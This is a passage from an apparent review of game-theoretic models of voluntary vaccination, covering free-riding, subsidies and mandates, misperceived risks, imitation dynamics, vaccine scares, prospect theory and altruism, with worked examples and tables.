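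Variation in r can even make the shortfall larger. If R0 is 15 and r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, equilibrium coverage is 74 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if everyone had the average r of 0.5. The share of people who ever catch the infection rises from 7 to 19 per cent. The optimum is still to vaccinate p_c, or 93 per cent of people, now chosen as those with the lowest r. Average losses are 0.467 at equilibrium and 0.436 at the optimum. The excess is again 7 per cent, even though nearly three times as many people catch the disease, because those who decline are the people who would lose most from vaccination.

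Ntais and Talias count people who decline a vaccine as free-riders only if its drawbacks outweigh the benefit to themselves but not the combined benefit to themselves and others. For someone with a severe allergy to the vaccine, the drawbacks may outweigh even the combined benefit, in which case a planner would not want that person vaccinated.

Differences in cost also explain why Brito and colleagues found free choice better than requiring everyone to be vaccinated. Compulsion doesn't benefit people who would choose the vaccine anyway, because they bear the same cost in both cases and a perfect vaccine protects them whatever others do. It makes those who would decline worse off, because their infection risk under free choice is smaller than their cost of vaccination. In the example above, the average loss is 0.5 if everyone has to be vaccinated and 0.467 under free choice.

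This is an argument only against mandates without exemptions. In the example, people who cannot safely have the vaccine face a 74 per cent risk of infection under free choice, and no risk if enough others are required to be vaccinated. Brito and colleagues themselves conclude that a planner with full information would compel some people to be vaccinated, and that taxes and subsidies could achieve the same result.

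Ma (2024), in *Vaccination Equilibrium*, lets both the benefits and the drawbacks of a vaccine vary, and finds that coverage under free choice is never exactly optimal but can be either too low or too high. It can be too high if, for example, an insurer pays for the vaccine, because people then ignore the cost of producing it. That raises coverage, while ignoring the protection the vaccine gives to others lowers it.

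Self-interest can also lead the wrong people to get vaccinated, a problem that total coverage doesn't measure. *Long-standing influenza vaccination policy is in accord with individual self-interest* (Galvani and colleagues, 2007) examines influenza, which kills mainly the elderly but spreads mainly through children. The elderly have the most to gain from their own vaccination, and official advice in the United States had long given them priority. Vaccinating children first might reduce transmission far more, but a child gains less from the vaccine than an elderly person.

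### Demand that falls with the disease

Economists describe the same feedback in terms of demand. In Geoffard and Philipson's analysis, people want a vaccine more when prevalence, the share of the population currently infected, is higher. Philipson later explained in a review why a private market then cannot eradicate a disease. Suppose the vaccine always has a price and nobody will pay it once prevalence falls below some level. As the disease died out, prevalence would fall below that level, and newborns from then on would go unvaccinated. The susceptible share would grow until each case again caused more than one new case, and the disease would return.

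This reasoning applies whether people look ahead or go only by current prevalence, and whether one company or many make the vaccine. A monopolist has an extra reason to keep the price high, since eradication would end demand for its product. But as in the classical model, the disease can return only if it doesn't die out by chance while cases are rare.

Philipson is pessimistic about public policy because a subsidy or a mandate for part of the population lowers prevalence, which weakens everyone else's reason to vaccinate. The classical model gives an extreme version of this crowding out. With an R0 of 15 and an r of 0.1, voluntary coverage is 92.6 per cent. If the government compels half of all parents to vaccinate, only 85 per cent of the other half will do so, and total coverage will still be 92.6 per cent. A partial mandate doesn't change total coverage until it covers more people than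 would have vaccinated voluntarily. Beyond that point, nobody outside the mandate vaccinates, so herd immunity requires a mandate that covers at least p_c of the population.

Sadique (2006), in *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility*, gives a possible real example of a mandate for one group reducing vaccination in another. American schools require vaccination, but coverage among children below school age was relatively low, perhaps because vaccinating schoolchildren had made the disease rarer. This is weak evidence, because coverage would also be low if parents simply waited until schools required a certificate. Sadique also objects to judging policy by whether it eradicates a disease, since governments usually intervene to make a disease less common, and eradication may cost more than it is worth.

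### What a payment, a fine or a mandate does

By Sadique's standard, a partial subsidy does better than Philipson's argument suggests. If the government pays half the cost of the vaccine, parents act as if r were 0.05 instead of 0.1. Coverage rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but infections fall by more than half because coverage was already close to the threshold. Coverage still falls short of the threshold as long as parents bear any of the cost. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues prove that under any market structure, with or without a subsidy, a vaccine that people buy can eliminate an endemic disease only if its price to them is zero.

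The table compares several policies for an R0 of 15 and an r of 0.1. The average loss includes illness, the drawbacks of vaccination and any hardship from restrictions. It excludes payments because they only transfer money from one person to another.

| Policy | Coverage | Share ever infected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 92.6% | 0.74% | 0.100 |
| Mandate for half of newborns | 92.6% | 0.74% | 0.100 |
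| Payment of half the vaccine's cost | 93.0% | 0.35% | 0.096 |
| Payment of the full cost, or an equal fine | 93.3% | 0 | 0.093 |
| Restrictions as burdensome as the vaccine | 93.3% | 0 | 0.100 |
| Mandate for everyone | 100% | 0 | 0.100 |

Full compensation reduces r to zero, at which any coverage from p_c upwards is an equilibrium, and the table shows the lowest. A larger payment would lead everyone to vaccinate, which is more than the optimum. Since the government cannot tell who needs persuading, it has to pay everyone who vaccinates, though more than 99 per cent of them would have done so without payment. This does not matter in the model, where the money is only a transfer, but it matters to a finance ministry that has to raise it through taxes.

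A fine of the same size on the unvaccinated has the same effect on their decisions. Restrictions, such as barring unvaccinated people from restaurants, can also bring coverage to the threshold, but the people who stay unvaccinated then suffer a hardship that benefits nobody. When the restrictions are just strict enough to stop the disease, everyone still loses r, the vaccinated from the vaccine and the unvaccinated from the restrictions. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas therefore leave restrictions out of their optimal policy. They recommend information campaigns that make the vaccine seem less burdensome, with payments added if the campaigns are not effective enough.

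They call this result surprising because many governments require vaccination for school or travel. It depends on the assumptions that everyone is identical and that restrictions serve only to influence whether people vaccinate. Keeping unvaccinated children out of a nursery during an outbreak also prevents infections directly, an effect the model leaves out.

### Contagiousness and the size of the subsidy

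Goodkin-Gold and colleagues asked how the ideal subsidy depends on R0, assuming a vaccine that protects some recipients completely and others not at all. If it works in 80 per cent of people, vaccinating everyone can eliminate the infection only when R0 is at most 5. For any R0 up to 5, the subsidy has to cover the whole price, because nobody will pay for protection against a disease that has been eliminated.

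Above an R0 of 5, the infection persists even if everyone is vaccinated, because the vaccine fails in some people and they can spread it. With an R0 of 10, an unvaccinated person has a 50 per cent risk of catching it even when everyone else is vaccinated. People then want the vaccine for their own protection. If its price is a tenth of the benefit to someone who would otherwise be certain to catch the disease, full coverage needs no subsidy once R0 is above about 5.6. Infections with an R0 below 1 need no subsidy either, since they die out without a vaccine. The ideal subsidy is therefore highest for moderately contagious diseases, where people have the most opportunity to free-ride.

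This hump disappears if the vaccine is perfect. It may not matter in practice for good vaccines, and is more relevant to weaker ones. With 97 per cent efficacy, which Goodkin-Gold and colleagues cite for measles, the subsidy would not start to fall until R0 reached 33, about twice the highest value in their list of diseases.

Market power changes the amounts far more. For a hypothetical HIV vaccine that is perfect and costs almost nothing to make, with an R0 of 4, competing manufacturers would sell enough to eliminate the disease without a subsidy. A monopolist would set the price at half the harm of an infection. Half the population would buy the vaccine and a quarter would be infected, compared with three quarters without a vaccine. The government would have to pay the monopolist three times the lifetime harm of an infection for every person vaccinated to persuade it to sell enough to end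 transmission, because doing so would destroy its market. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues suggest that governments negotiate bulk purchases instead.

### When the government cannot see people's costs

A planner who wants the people with the lowest costs to vaccinate does not need to know who they are, because they will be the first to accept an offer made equally to everyone. Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information*, work out how large the offer should be when the government knows only how costs are distributed. In one version of their model, the vaccine costs everyone the same, but the harm from infection varies evenly from zero to some maximum, and each person knows only their own. A payment of one third of the vaccine's cost then always leads to optimal coverage, provided that some people would vaccinate without it. If the vaccine costs 24 per cent of what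 the most vulnerable person would expect to lose in an unvaccinated population, the payment reduces the unvaccinated share from 49 to 40 per cent.

A payment this small is enough because Amann and Alyousuf assume that infection risk is proportional to the unvaccinated share. Their model has no herd immunity threshold, and at the optimum the disease is still common enough that people have reason to vaccinate for their own sake. In the classical model, they no longer have that reason at the optimum. With an R0 of 15 and r spread evenly between 0 and 1, a uniform payment to everyone vaccinated would have to equal 93 per cent of the harm of an infection to compensate the last person needed for herd immunity in full.

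The shape of the risk curve also determines whether subsidies become more or less effective as they grow. In *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?* (2026), Amann and Alyousuf find that subsidies and pressure on the unvaccinated reinforce each other, because each reduction in the net cost of vaccination has more effect than the one before. The classical model implies that each reduction has less effect, because coverage responds strongly to r when r is high and hardly at all when r is low. *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* (2026), which models changes in how people think about vaccination, reports still sharper jumps. Near a critical cost, a reduction of 0.005 raised coverage by about 70 percentage points, but elsewhere the same reduction had almost no effect. A government that relied on the wrong model could therefore spend its money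 where it has the least effect.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), by contrast, assumes that people also differ in how much their vaccination protects others, and that the government may know only the average. Under these assumptions, the best policy is either to require vaccination or not to intervene, rather than to subsidize it. A subsidy attracts people who were already close to accepting the vaccine, and some may be cautious people who wear masks and avoid crowds, and so would have infected few others. Amann and Alyousuf avoid this difficulty by assuming that every unvaccinated person adds equally to the risk. Whether a uniform subsidy is good policy therefore depends partly on whether the people it persuades would otherwise have spread the disease.

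## What people are assumed to know: true risks, perceived risks and imitation

The classical model assumes perfect information. Parents in the model know how harmful the vaccine and the disease are, what the current coverage is, how coverage determines an unvaccinated child's risk of infection, and how large that risk is over a lifetime, not just this month. Hardly any parent knows all of this, so it matters which of these assumptions the result depends on.

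### Four kinds of mistake

Parents act on the risks they perceive, so the formula for p* still gives equilibrium coverage if r is the perceived harm of the vaccine relative to that of the disease. For an infection with an R0 of 15 and a true r of 0.1, well-informed parents would stop vaccinating at 92.6 per cent coverage. If parents think the vaccine is five times as harmful as it is, r becomes 0.5 and coverage falls to 86.7 per cent. If they think the disease is twice as harmful as it is, r becomes 0.05 and coverage rises to 93.0 per cent. But exaggerating the severity of the disease can never raise coverage to the herd immunity threshold of 93.3 per cent, because parents still know that nobody catches the disease at that level of coverage.

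Underestimating coverage can take a population past the herd immunity threshold. If all parents think coverage is one percentage point lower than it is, they keep vaccinating until they believe it has reached 92.6 per cent. Actual coverage is then 93.6 per cent, and the infection disappears. If they think coverage is one point higher than it is, they stop at 91.6 per cent, and the share of people who ever catch the infection more than doubles.

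Parents may also know the coverage but not how it affects risk. A natural guess is that the risk falls in proportion to the unvaccinated share, so that half as many unvaccinated children means half the risk. Parents who guess this way, and are right about the risk before the vaccine existed, underestimate the risk at most levels of coverage but overestimate it at the herd immunity threshold, where they put it at 6.2 per cent and the true figure is zero. Under this guess, coverage stops at 89.3 per cent with an r of 0.1, but reaches 94.6 per cent with an r of 0.05, which is enough for herd immunity.

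The fourth mistake is to judge the risk by current cases. In the SIR model with births, the steady number of cases falls in a straight line as coverage rises, but the lifetime risk of infection stays high until coverage is close to the threshold. Parents who judge the risk by cases, and who were right about it before the vaccine existed, perceive a risk of p_c − p. They stop vaccinating when this equals r, at a coverage of p_c − r. If r is 0.1, coverage stops at 83.3 per cent and one person in ten catches the infection, compared with one in 135 if parents knew the true risk.

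| What parents believe (R0 = 15, true r = 0.1) | Coverage | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92.6% | 0.74% |
| The vaccine is five times as harmful as it is | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| The disease is twice as harmful as it is | 93.0% | 0.35% |
| Coverage is one point lower than it is | 93.6% | 0 |
| Coverage is one point higher than it is | 91.6% | 1.7% |
| Risk is proportional to the unvaccinated share | 89.3% | 4.0% |
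| Risk is proportional to current cases | 83.3% | 10% |
| Risk never falls below 15 per cent | 100% | 0 |

In these examples all parents make the same mistake, but coverage can still depend on those who make it when only some do. Suppose that 30 per cent of parents are sceptics who think the vaccine is half as bad as the disease, and the rest see almost no harm in it. All the other parents vaccinate, and so do just over half of the sceptics, which brings coverage to 86.7 per cent. Coverage would be the same if every parent were a sceptic, because the others' vaccination gives sceptics a reason to decline. If only 10 per cent of parents are sceptics, they all decline, and coverage is 90 per cent.

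*Optimal vaccination choice, vaccination games, and rational exemption* analyses a population divided in this way into "pro" and "anti" vaccinators. Unless the pro-vaccinators see no drawback at all in the vaccine, the disease cannot be eliminated, whether the two groups choose at the same time or one chooses first and the other responds. A social planner can eliminate it, but only by counting just the anti-vaccinators' preferences. Presumably this works because the planner then ignores the vaccine's drawbacks for the pro-vaccinators and asks them to vaccinate for the others' benefit.

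### A risk that never disappears

As the last row of the table shows, the impossibility result requires only that the risk parents perceive at the herd immunity threshold is smaller than r. Voluntary coverage then stays below the threshold, even if parents are wrong about everything else. If they instead believe that an unvaccinated child runs a risk greater than r at any level of coverage, they keep vaccinating out of self-interest, and coverage passes the threshold. The result therefore applies only to people who know that other people's vaccination protects them.

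Such a belief can be reasonable, since travellers can bring a disease back to a country that has eliminated it. In *Statistical physics of vaccination*, Wang, Bauch and colleagues (2016) describe models in which coverage has a fixed part, which reflects awareness of how serious the disease is, and a part that rises and falls with the number of cases. The infection can disappear for good only if the fixed part alone is above the threshold. Western countries have kept coverage that high against polio and diphtheria for decades. Vaccination was in effect compulsory in many of them, which would explain the high coverage regardless of what people believed, but Wang and colleagues note that coverage also stayed that high in countries where vaccination was voluntary.

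The perceived risk of a vaccine can also depend on coverage. Parents who hear about side effects but don't compare them with the number of vaccinations may think the vaccine is becoming more dangerous as more children receive it, even though the risk to each child is the same. In a model of this mistake that Wang and colleagues review, some people always accept a new vaccine because there are few reports of harm at first. Later, reports accumulate just as the disease becomes rare. Elimination is still possible, but only if people still fear the disease enough to keep coverage above the herd immunity threshold when there are no cases.

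### Vaccine scares

In a vaccine scare, r rises suddenly because of an allegation about the vaccine. England and Wales had two large scares. The first, in the 1970s, concerned the whole-cell vaccine against pertussis (whooping cough), and the second began in 1998 with the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Bhattacharyya and Bauch point out in *Mathematical models of the interplay between individual vaccinating decisions and disease dynamics* that coverage fell in both cases despite a lack of good evidence that the vaccines were dangerous.

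Bauch and Earn concluded from the classical model that vaccine scares tend to reduce coverage more for more contagious infections, such as measles and pertussis, but this is true only of severe scares. If parents come to think the vaccine is twice as bad as the disease, none of them vaccinate, whatever the infection. A population that had almost reached the herd immunity threshold then loses 80 percentage points of coverage if R0 is 5 and 93 points if R0 is 15. If r, the perceived risk of vaccination relative to infection, rises only from near zero to 0.5, coverage falls by 20 points for an R0 of 5 and by less than 7 for an R0 of 15. Coverage falls further for the more contagious of these two infections only if r goes above about 0.92.

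They also conclude that coverage is hard to restore, even after perceived risk has fallen a long way. Suppose that R0 is 15 and a scare raises r from 0.1 to 2. At first, a parent who declines vaccination avoids an expected loss of 1.9 times the harm of an infection. Declining still avoids a loss of 1.07 when coverage is close to zero and almost every unvaccinated child catches the disease, so the incentive to refuse stays strong throughout the fall. If r then returns to 0.1, the gain from vaccinating is 0.83 when coverage is zero, 0.57 when it is 80 per cent and only 0.07 when it is 92 per cent, so the incentive to vaccinate weakens as coverage recovers. This explains a slow recovery only if people react more slowly when they have less to gain, and the classical model does not specify whether they do.

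Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, propose a different explanation for the slow recovery of pertussis vaccine uptake in England and Wales, which took from 1978 to 1992 to climb from 30 to 91 per cent. In their model, people copy one another and the vaccine gives only partial protection, 40 per cent in one example. Coverage then has two stable levels over a range of costs. It collapses when the vaccine's perceived cost rises past one point, but recovers only when the cost falls to a second, much lower point. With so weak a vaccine, other people's vaccination can make one's own more worthwhile, because a vaccinated person who is exposed to less infection is more likely to escape it. High coverage became more fragile when Fu and colleagues gave just 2 per cent of the population a fixed aversion to the vaccine.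 They did not fit the model to the pertussis figures, so it shows only that a population could get stuck at low coverage in this way.

### Copying other parents

To describe how fast coverage changes, a model needs a rule for how people change their minds. In Bauch's 2005 model, parents learn from one another instead of calculating an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues call this model the first application of imitation dynamics to vaccination.

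Let p be the share of parents who favour vaccination, which is also the coverage among newborns. Parents meet others at a constant rate. A meeting between one who vaccinates and one who does not happens in proportion to p(1 − p), and only such a meeting can change anyone's mind. The parent whose choice looks worse may then switch, with a probability proportional to how much better the other choice looks. If infection counts as a loss of 1 and parents believe that the chance of infection is m times the infected share i, vaccination looks better by mi − r. Coverage therefore changes at the rate

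dp/dt = k p(1 − p)(mi − r),

where k measures how fast parents learn from each other. The equations for the susceptible and infected shares are the same as in the classical model, except that the coverage p now varies over time.

Parents in this model are less than rational in two ways. They consider an alternative only after meeting someone who has chosen it, so vaccination would never start in a population where nobody vaccinates. They also judge the risk by current prevalence, which is the fourth mistake described above.

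Coverage rises while i is above r/m and falls while it is below. If the level of infection was already below r/m before the vaccine existed, the vaccine never catches on. Otherwise the model has an equilibrium at which i equals r/m, some parents vaccinate and the infection persists. There is also an equilibrium in which everybody vaccinates and the infection has gone, because no parent is declining the vaccine for others to copy, but it is unstable. As soon as a few parents decline, others see them avoid the vaccine's drawbacks at no risk and follow them. Elimination is therefore impossible here as well, although these parents know nothing of epidemic theory and only see that there are no cases.

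The speed of learning, k, affects whether coverage settles at the equilibrium, but not where the equilibrium is. After a period of high coverage, cases are rare and parents gradually stop vaccinating their children. Unvaccinated children accumulate for years before there are enough of them to sustain an epidemic. The epidemic then frightens parents into vaccinating again, and the cycle repeats. These swings die down if learning is slow but continue forever if it is fast enough.

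Wang and colleagues give an example with an R0 of 15, in which parents respond to cases as they remember them, with an average memory of four months. At least 75 per cent of parents always vaccinate. Coverage eventually settles into a cycle of about 12 years. After epidemics it climbs as high as 96 per cent, which is above the herd immunity threshold, but it stays above the threshold for only a few years because parents' fear fades as the epidemic ends. Average coverage over the long run is below 80 per cent, and the infection never disappears.

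Such cycles occur only if parents react strongly to changes in perceived risk and react together. Reluga, Bauch and Galvani (2006), in *Evolving public perceptions and stability in vaccine uptake*, found that coverage is less stable when people perceive the risks similarly. If their views differ, only some of them decide to vaccinate each time cases rise.

### A test on two vaccine scares

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested the imitation model against the two vaccine scares in England and Wales. They chose scares because coverage is roughly constant at other times, and almost any model can reproduce a constant. They were also puzzled that coverage took four to five years to reach its lowest point, even though newspapers and television spread the allegations almost immediately. Imitation might explain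 the delay, if refusal had to spread from parent to parent.

Nobody had measured how dangerous parents thought the vaccines were from year to year, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya had to assume it. They tried five curves for perceived vaccine risk. The simplest jumps at the start of the scare and then declines in a straight line. The most flexible has five adjustable numbers and rises, stays level, then declines. For each curve, they compared the full model with three reduced versions that left out copying, the response to the number of cases, or both. With both left out, coverage follows the curve. They scored all 20 combinations using AICc, which rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable number.

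With the four simpler curves, the full model scored better than the reduced versions for both scares. Copying delayed the low point of coverage, which matched the records. The response to cases reproduced small waves in uptake during the recovery from the pertussis scare, when a surge in vaccination followed each of two epidemics. In the version that responded to cases without copying, coverage fluctuated far too much.

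With the most flexible curve, however, the version with neither copying nor a response to cases scored better in three of four comparisons. Bauch and Bhattacharyya reply that a curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit anything, and that there may be no known process that would produce such a convenient curve. This is a fair point, but it also means the test cannot rule out the simplest explanation, that alarm about the vaccine grew slowly and then faded regardless of the number of cases.

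The forecasts are more persuasive. Using data only up to 1977, the model could not predict the rest of the pertussis scare. With data from 1978 added, when a large epidemic began, it predicted both coverage and cases fairly well until 1988, even though it was not yet clear in 1978 that coverage had stopped falling. It predicted one later epidemic, and the surge in vaccination after it, a year too early. For MMR, the model had little success until it was given data up to 2005, when coverage was already recovering, and its forecast ran only to 2009. For most of the MMR scare, measles cases were so few that their number depended largely on chance, which a model of averages cannot capture.

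The best fit implies that the perceived risk of the vaccine rose 27-fold at the start of the pertussis scare and about fourfold at the start of the MMR scare. These figures are inferred from the model, not measured from opinion. A higher perceived vaccine risk in the model can compensate for predicting too many cases, and the model did predict too large an epidemic early in the pertussis scare. It also cannot predict when a scare will begin. The surges in vaccination after epidemics are consistent with parents weighing the risks to their own child, but they would also occur if doctors pressed harder for vaccination during an outbreak.

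### The first years of a new vaccine

The classical model describes a long-established vaccination programme. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* finds that free-riding among rational parents would take two to five years to appear in a new programme, rather than the decades one might expect while the disease is still common.

The players in this game are successive years of newborns, whose parents choose for them. Children can get a free vaccine at one particular age, and an unvaccinated child's risk depends on what parents in earlier and later years choose. The disease resembles measles and does most harm to the youngest children. A computer simulates the epidemic, then raises or lowers coverage in each birth year according to which choice would have been better for those children. It repeats this a thousand times, until vaccinating and declining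 are equally good. These parents know even more than those in the classical model, because they correctly foresee the choices of people who are not yet parents.

In the first year, almost every child would catch the disease young without the vaccine, so everyone vaccinates. A few years later, vaccinated children protect newborns well enough that some parents decline. These parents also benefit from delay, because if their refusal contributes to an epidemic some years later, their own children will be older and in less danger by then. Newborns at that time will be at the most dangerous age, so their parents have reason to vaccinate again.

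The paper models eight scenarios, varying how dangerous the disease is, whether the vaccine is 95 or 70 per cent effective, and whether cases arrive from abroad. When the disease is dangerous, coverage stays near 100 per cent for the first four or five years, then falls but remains fairly high. When it is milder, coverage swings widely, and in some years no parents vaccinate. Imported cases make coverage steadier because they preserve some risk after local transmission has stopped.

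These results also affect how large safety trials need to be. A trial needs more participants to rule out a smaller risk, and the largest vaccine risk that parents will accept drops within a few years of the vaccine's introduction. A trial large enough to satisfy the first parents may therefore be too small to satisfy later ones. The speed of this decline is less certain than the reason for it, because the paper's range of vaccine risks illustrates what could happen and does not describe any actual vaccine. Parents who learn by copying others, as in the imitation model, would presumably take longer to discover that they can free-ride.

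### Public information

In Bauch's imitation model, parents hear about vaccination only from other parents. d’Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012), in *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome*, add a health service that speaks to all of them. It tells parents that the vaccine is very safe and that the disease is dangerous, and it says so whether or not there are any cases. Coverage then changes at the rate

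dp/dt = k(1 − p)[(θi − αp)p + ψ].

Here θi is the disease risk that parents perceive from current cases, and αp is the perceived vaccine risk, which grows with coverage because these parents judge it by the number of side effects they hear about. The difference between the two is multiplied by p because private persuasion requires meeting someone who vaccinates. The new term, ψ, is the strength of the public effort, which works on everyone who does not yet vaccinate, without such a meeting.

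Without infection, i is zero and coverage settles where αp² = ψ, so p = √(ψ/α). For an R0 of 15, this is above the herd immunity threshold if ψ is more than 0.87α, and the infection then disappears and cannot return. If ψ is at least as large as α, everyone vaccinates. With a weaker campaign, where ψ is below 0.87α, the infection persists, but coverage is higher and fluctuates less than it would without the campaign.

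The campaign works because it gives parents the fixed belief under which the impossibility result no longer holds. d'Onofrio and colleagues argue that a health service has no other way to keep coverage from declining when a disease becomes rare. This is in some tension with honest advice, because telling parents that an unvaccinated child is in danger would be untrue in a closed population without the infection. The message is defensible where the disease could return from abroad, or if it is about the danger to everyone if many parents stopped vaccinating.

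d’Onofrio and colleagues apply the model to Italy, where some childhood vaccines were compulsory and MMR was only recommended. In 1996 coverage with the compulsory vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis was between 90 and 99 per cent in every region, while MMR coverage averaged 56 per cent. (Pertussis vaccination was itself only recommended, but children received it with the other two.) From 1998 the authorities put all childhood vaccines on one schedule, offered MMR free of charge along with the others, and later paid for a national campaign. MMR remained voluntary, and coverage reached 77 per cent in 2003 and 90 per cent in 2008. To produce this rise by imitation alone, the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease would have had to fall 20-fold, which d’Onofrio and colleagues consider implausible.

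This is reasonable evidence that the authorities made a difference, but weak evidence that information did, because the vaccine became free and easier to get at the same time and ψ includes all of these changes. The calculation also uses only two observations, the coverage in 1996 and in 2008, and treats each as a steady state. d’Onofrio and colleagues acknowledge that a model without behaviour, in which coverage simply rises over time, might predict the increase about as well.

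### Open-minded imitation

Imitation can produce lower coverage than rational self-interest does. Consider an infection like influenza, for which people decide again before every season. Afterwards each person compares his or her own loss with that of one other person chosen at random, and may switch to that person's choice. Most models give the probability of switching by a Fermi function,

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

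where d is how much worse the person did than the other, and β is how sensitive people are to the difference. When d is zero, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 if the other person did much better and 0 if the other did much worse.

*Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (Xin, Gerberry and Just, 2018) models a vaccine that costs 1 and an infection that costs 12. At the Nash equilibrium, one unvaccinated person in twelve falls ill, so both choices cost 1 on average. But a vaccinated person who looks at someone unvaccinated will usually see that they stayed well at no cost. The other person will have lost 12, which is 11 more than the vaccine cost, only one time in twelve. A rational person would give that rare case eleven times the weight of a common one. The Fermi function, which gives the probability of imitating the other person, cannot do this because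 a probability cannot exceed 1. Frequent small regrets about vaccination therefore outweigh rare large regrets about illness, and people abandon the vaccine. With an R0 of 2.5 and a β of 1, coverage settles at 52 per cent, compared with 58 per cent at the Nash equilibrium and a herd immunity threshold of 60 per cent.

Xin and colleagues change the formula to

1/(α + e^(−βd)),

where α is at least 1 (and has nothing to do with the α of the Italian model). A high α means that people seldom think about switching, but when they do, they will try the other choice unless it turned out much worse than their own. The paper calls this open-mindedness. Small differences in cost now hardly matter, because about as many people switch one way as the other. A large difference still matters, since almost nobody copies a person who has just been ill. The rare infections therefore count for more, and coverage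 rises. In the same example it is 57 per cent for an α of 10 and 59.5 per cent for an α of 100, which is above the Nash equilibrium.

With suitable values of α and β, coverage can come arbitrarily close to the herd immunity threshold, which is also the social optimum here. Coverage cannot reach the threshold, because at that point no unvaccinated person falls ill and every comparison favours not vaccinating.

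I doubt that people are this open-minded. An α of 100 means that they consider switching about once in a hundred seasons, although other versions of the formula give the same equilibrium with more frequent changes of mind. Xin and colleagues support their formula with an experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma and could imitate each other. But the values fitted to that experiment correspond to an α of only about 1.1 for players who switched from cooperating to refusing, and indicate a reluctance to change for those who switched the other way.

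## How people are assumed to choose, and whom they care about

Parents with accurate information may still not behave as the classical model predicts. In that model, "rational self-interest" means that people choose the option with the better expected outcome, consider only what happens to themselves or their own child, and treat everyone else's choice as fixed. A modeller can change any of these three assumptions while keeping the others.

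### Choosing the better option most of the time

In the classical model, every parent vaccinates if the infection risk π(p) is slightly above the relative vaccination cost r, and no parent does if it is slightly below. Real choices are less exact, because people judge risks roughly and have passing moods. Game theorists represent this with a smoothed best response, in which people are more likely to choose an option the better it is. The probability of vaccinating is then

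1/(1 + e^(−β(π(p) − r))),

where β is how sensitive people are to the difference. This is the Fermi function from the imitation models, but here parents compare the two options directly instead of comparing themselves with someone else. If β is zero they toss a coin, and as β grows they approach exact maximisation.

If parents choose once, at birth, coverage equals this probability, and inexact choice moves it towards 50 per cent. At the Nash equilibrium p*, vaccinating and declining are equally good, so only half of these parents would vaccinate. If p* is above one half, coverage has to be lower than p*, so that a higher risk of infection persuades more of them. If p* is below one half, inexact choice raises coverage, because some people take a vaccine that is not worth having. For an R0 of 15 the results are:

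| Sensitivity, β | Coverage if r = 0.1 | Coverage if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 42.0% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 29.2% |
| Exact maximisation | 92.6% | 0% |

When there is no infection, fewer than half of these parents choose the vaccine. Their inexact choices can therefore produce herd immunity only if the threshold is below 50 per cent, which means R0 is below 2.

Xu and Cressman (2014), in *Disease Control through Voluntary Vaccination Decisions Based on the Smoothed Best Response*, reached the opposite conclusion for people who can decide repeatedly. Unvaccinated people in their model decide at a steady rate whether to vaccinate, comparing the vaccine's cost with the current rate of infection. If they always choose the better option, they all stop vaccinating when the disease becomes rare, so it persists whenever the vaccine has any cost. If they sometimes choose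 wrongly, some still vaccinate when there are no cases. Vaccination is permanent in this model, whereas a refusal lasts only until the next decision, so these mistakes raise vaccination coverage over time.

In one example, the disease has an R0 of 1.25, meaning that each case would lead to 1.25 others without vaccination. People who choose almost at random accept the vaccine in nearly half of their decisions even when there is no disease. Each case then leads to only 0.91 others, and the disease dies out. But an infection with an R0 this low needs only 20 per cent coverage for herd immunity. For an R0 of 15 and a lifetime of 75 years, the same formula requires nearly one in five unvaccinated people to accept the vaccine each year with no cases around, and few people would make that mistake so often.

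Xu and Cressman infer that better information can make a disease harder to control unless the perceived cost of the vaccine also falls. At zero cost the comparison reverses, because exact maximisers vaccinate whenever there is any infection, while inexact ones still decline about half the time when infection is rare.

### Prospect theory

People may also depart from expected utility in a systematic way. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss counts roughly twice as much as a gain of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula in which a loss with probability x receives the weight

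w(x) = x^δ/(x^δ + (1 − x)^δ)^(1/δ),

and estimated δ at 0.69. A 4.2 per cent chance of a loss then has the same weight as 10 per cent would have for someone who maximises expected utility.

The extra weight on losses lowers coverage if parents regard the vaccine's harm as a loss and the illness it prevents as a gain. Doubling the weight on the vaccine's harm then raises r from 0.1 to 0.2, and for an R0 of 15 coverage falls from 92.6 to 91.7 per cent. If parents instead measure everything from perfect health, side effects and illness are both losses, and doubling both leaves the comparison unchanged.

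The effect of overweighting small probabilities depends on the kind of harm the vaccine does. When the harm is certain, such as a sore arm, and r is 0.1, parents keep vaccinating until the risk of infection falls to 4.2 per cent, because they exaggerate the small risk that remains. Coverage rises to 93.0 per cent, and the share of people who ever catch the infection falls from 0.74 to 0.29 per cent.

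Now suppose the harm is a complication that affects one recipient in a thousand and is a hundred times as bad as a case of the disease. The true r is still 0.1, but a probability of one in a thousand receives a weight of 0.0084, so the vaccine seems 84 per cent as bad as the disease. In an unvaccinated population the risk of infection is 93 per cent, which the formula weights at only 0.82, so nobody vaccinates. If the vaccine and the disease both carry a small chance of the same harm, such as death, the weights have no effect, because the larger probability always receives the larger weight.

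In a closed population, the impossibility result still holds under prospect theory. People may exaggerate a small risk of infection, but at the herd immunity threshold the risk is zero, so it has no weight in their decision.

### Caring about other people

An altruistic parent also counts the infections that a child would otherwise pass on. In the classical model, each vaccination below the threshold prevents exactly one infection on average. An unvaccinated child would have caught it with probability π(p), so the expected number of infections prevented in other people is 1 − π(p). If parents give harm to others a weight a, where 0 is complete selfishness and 1 is equal concern for everyone, they vaccinate as long as

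π(p) + a(1 − π(p)) > r.

If a is smaller than r, coverage stops at

p = 1 − (1 − a)/((1 − r)R0),

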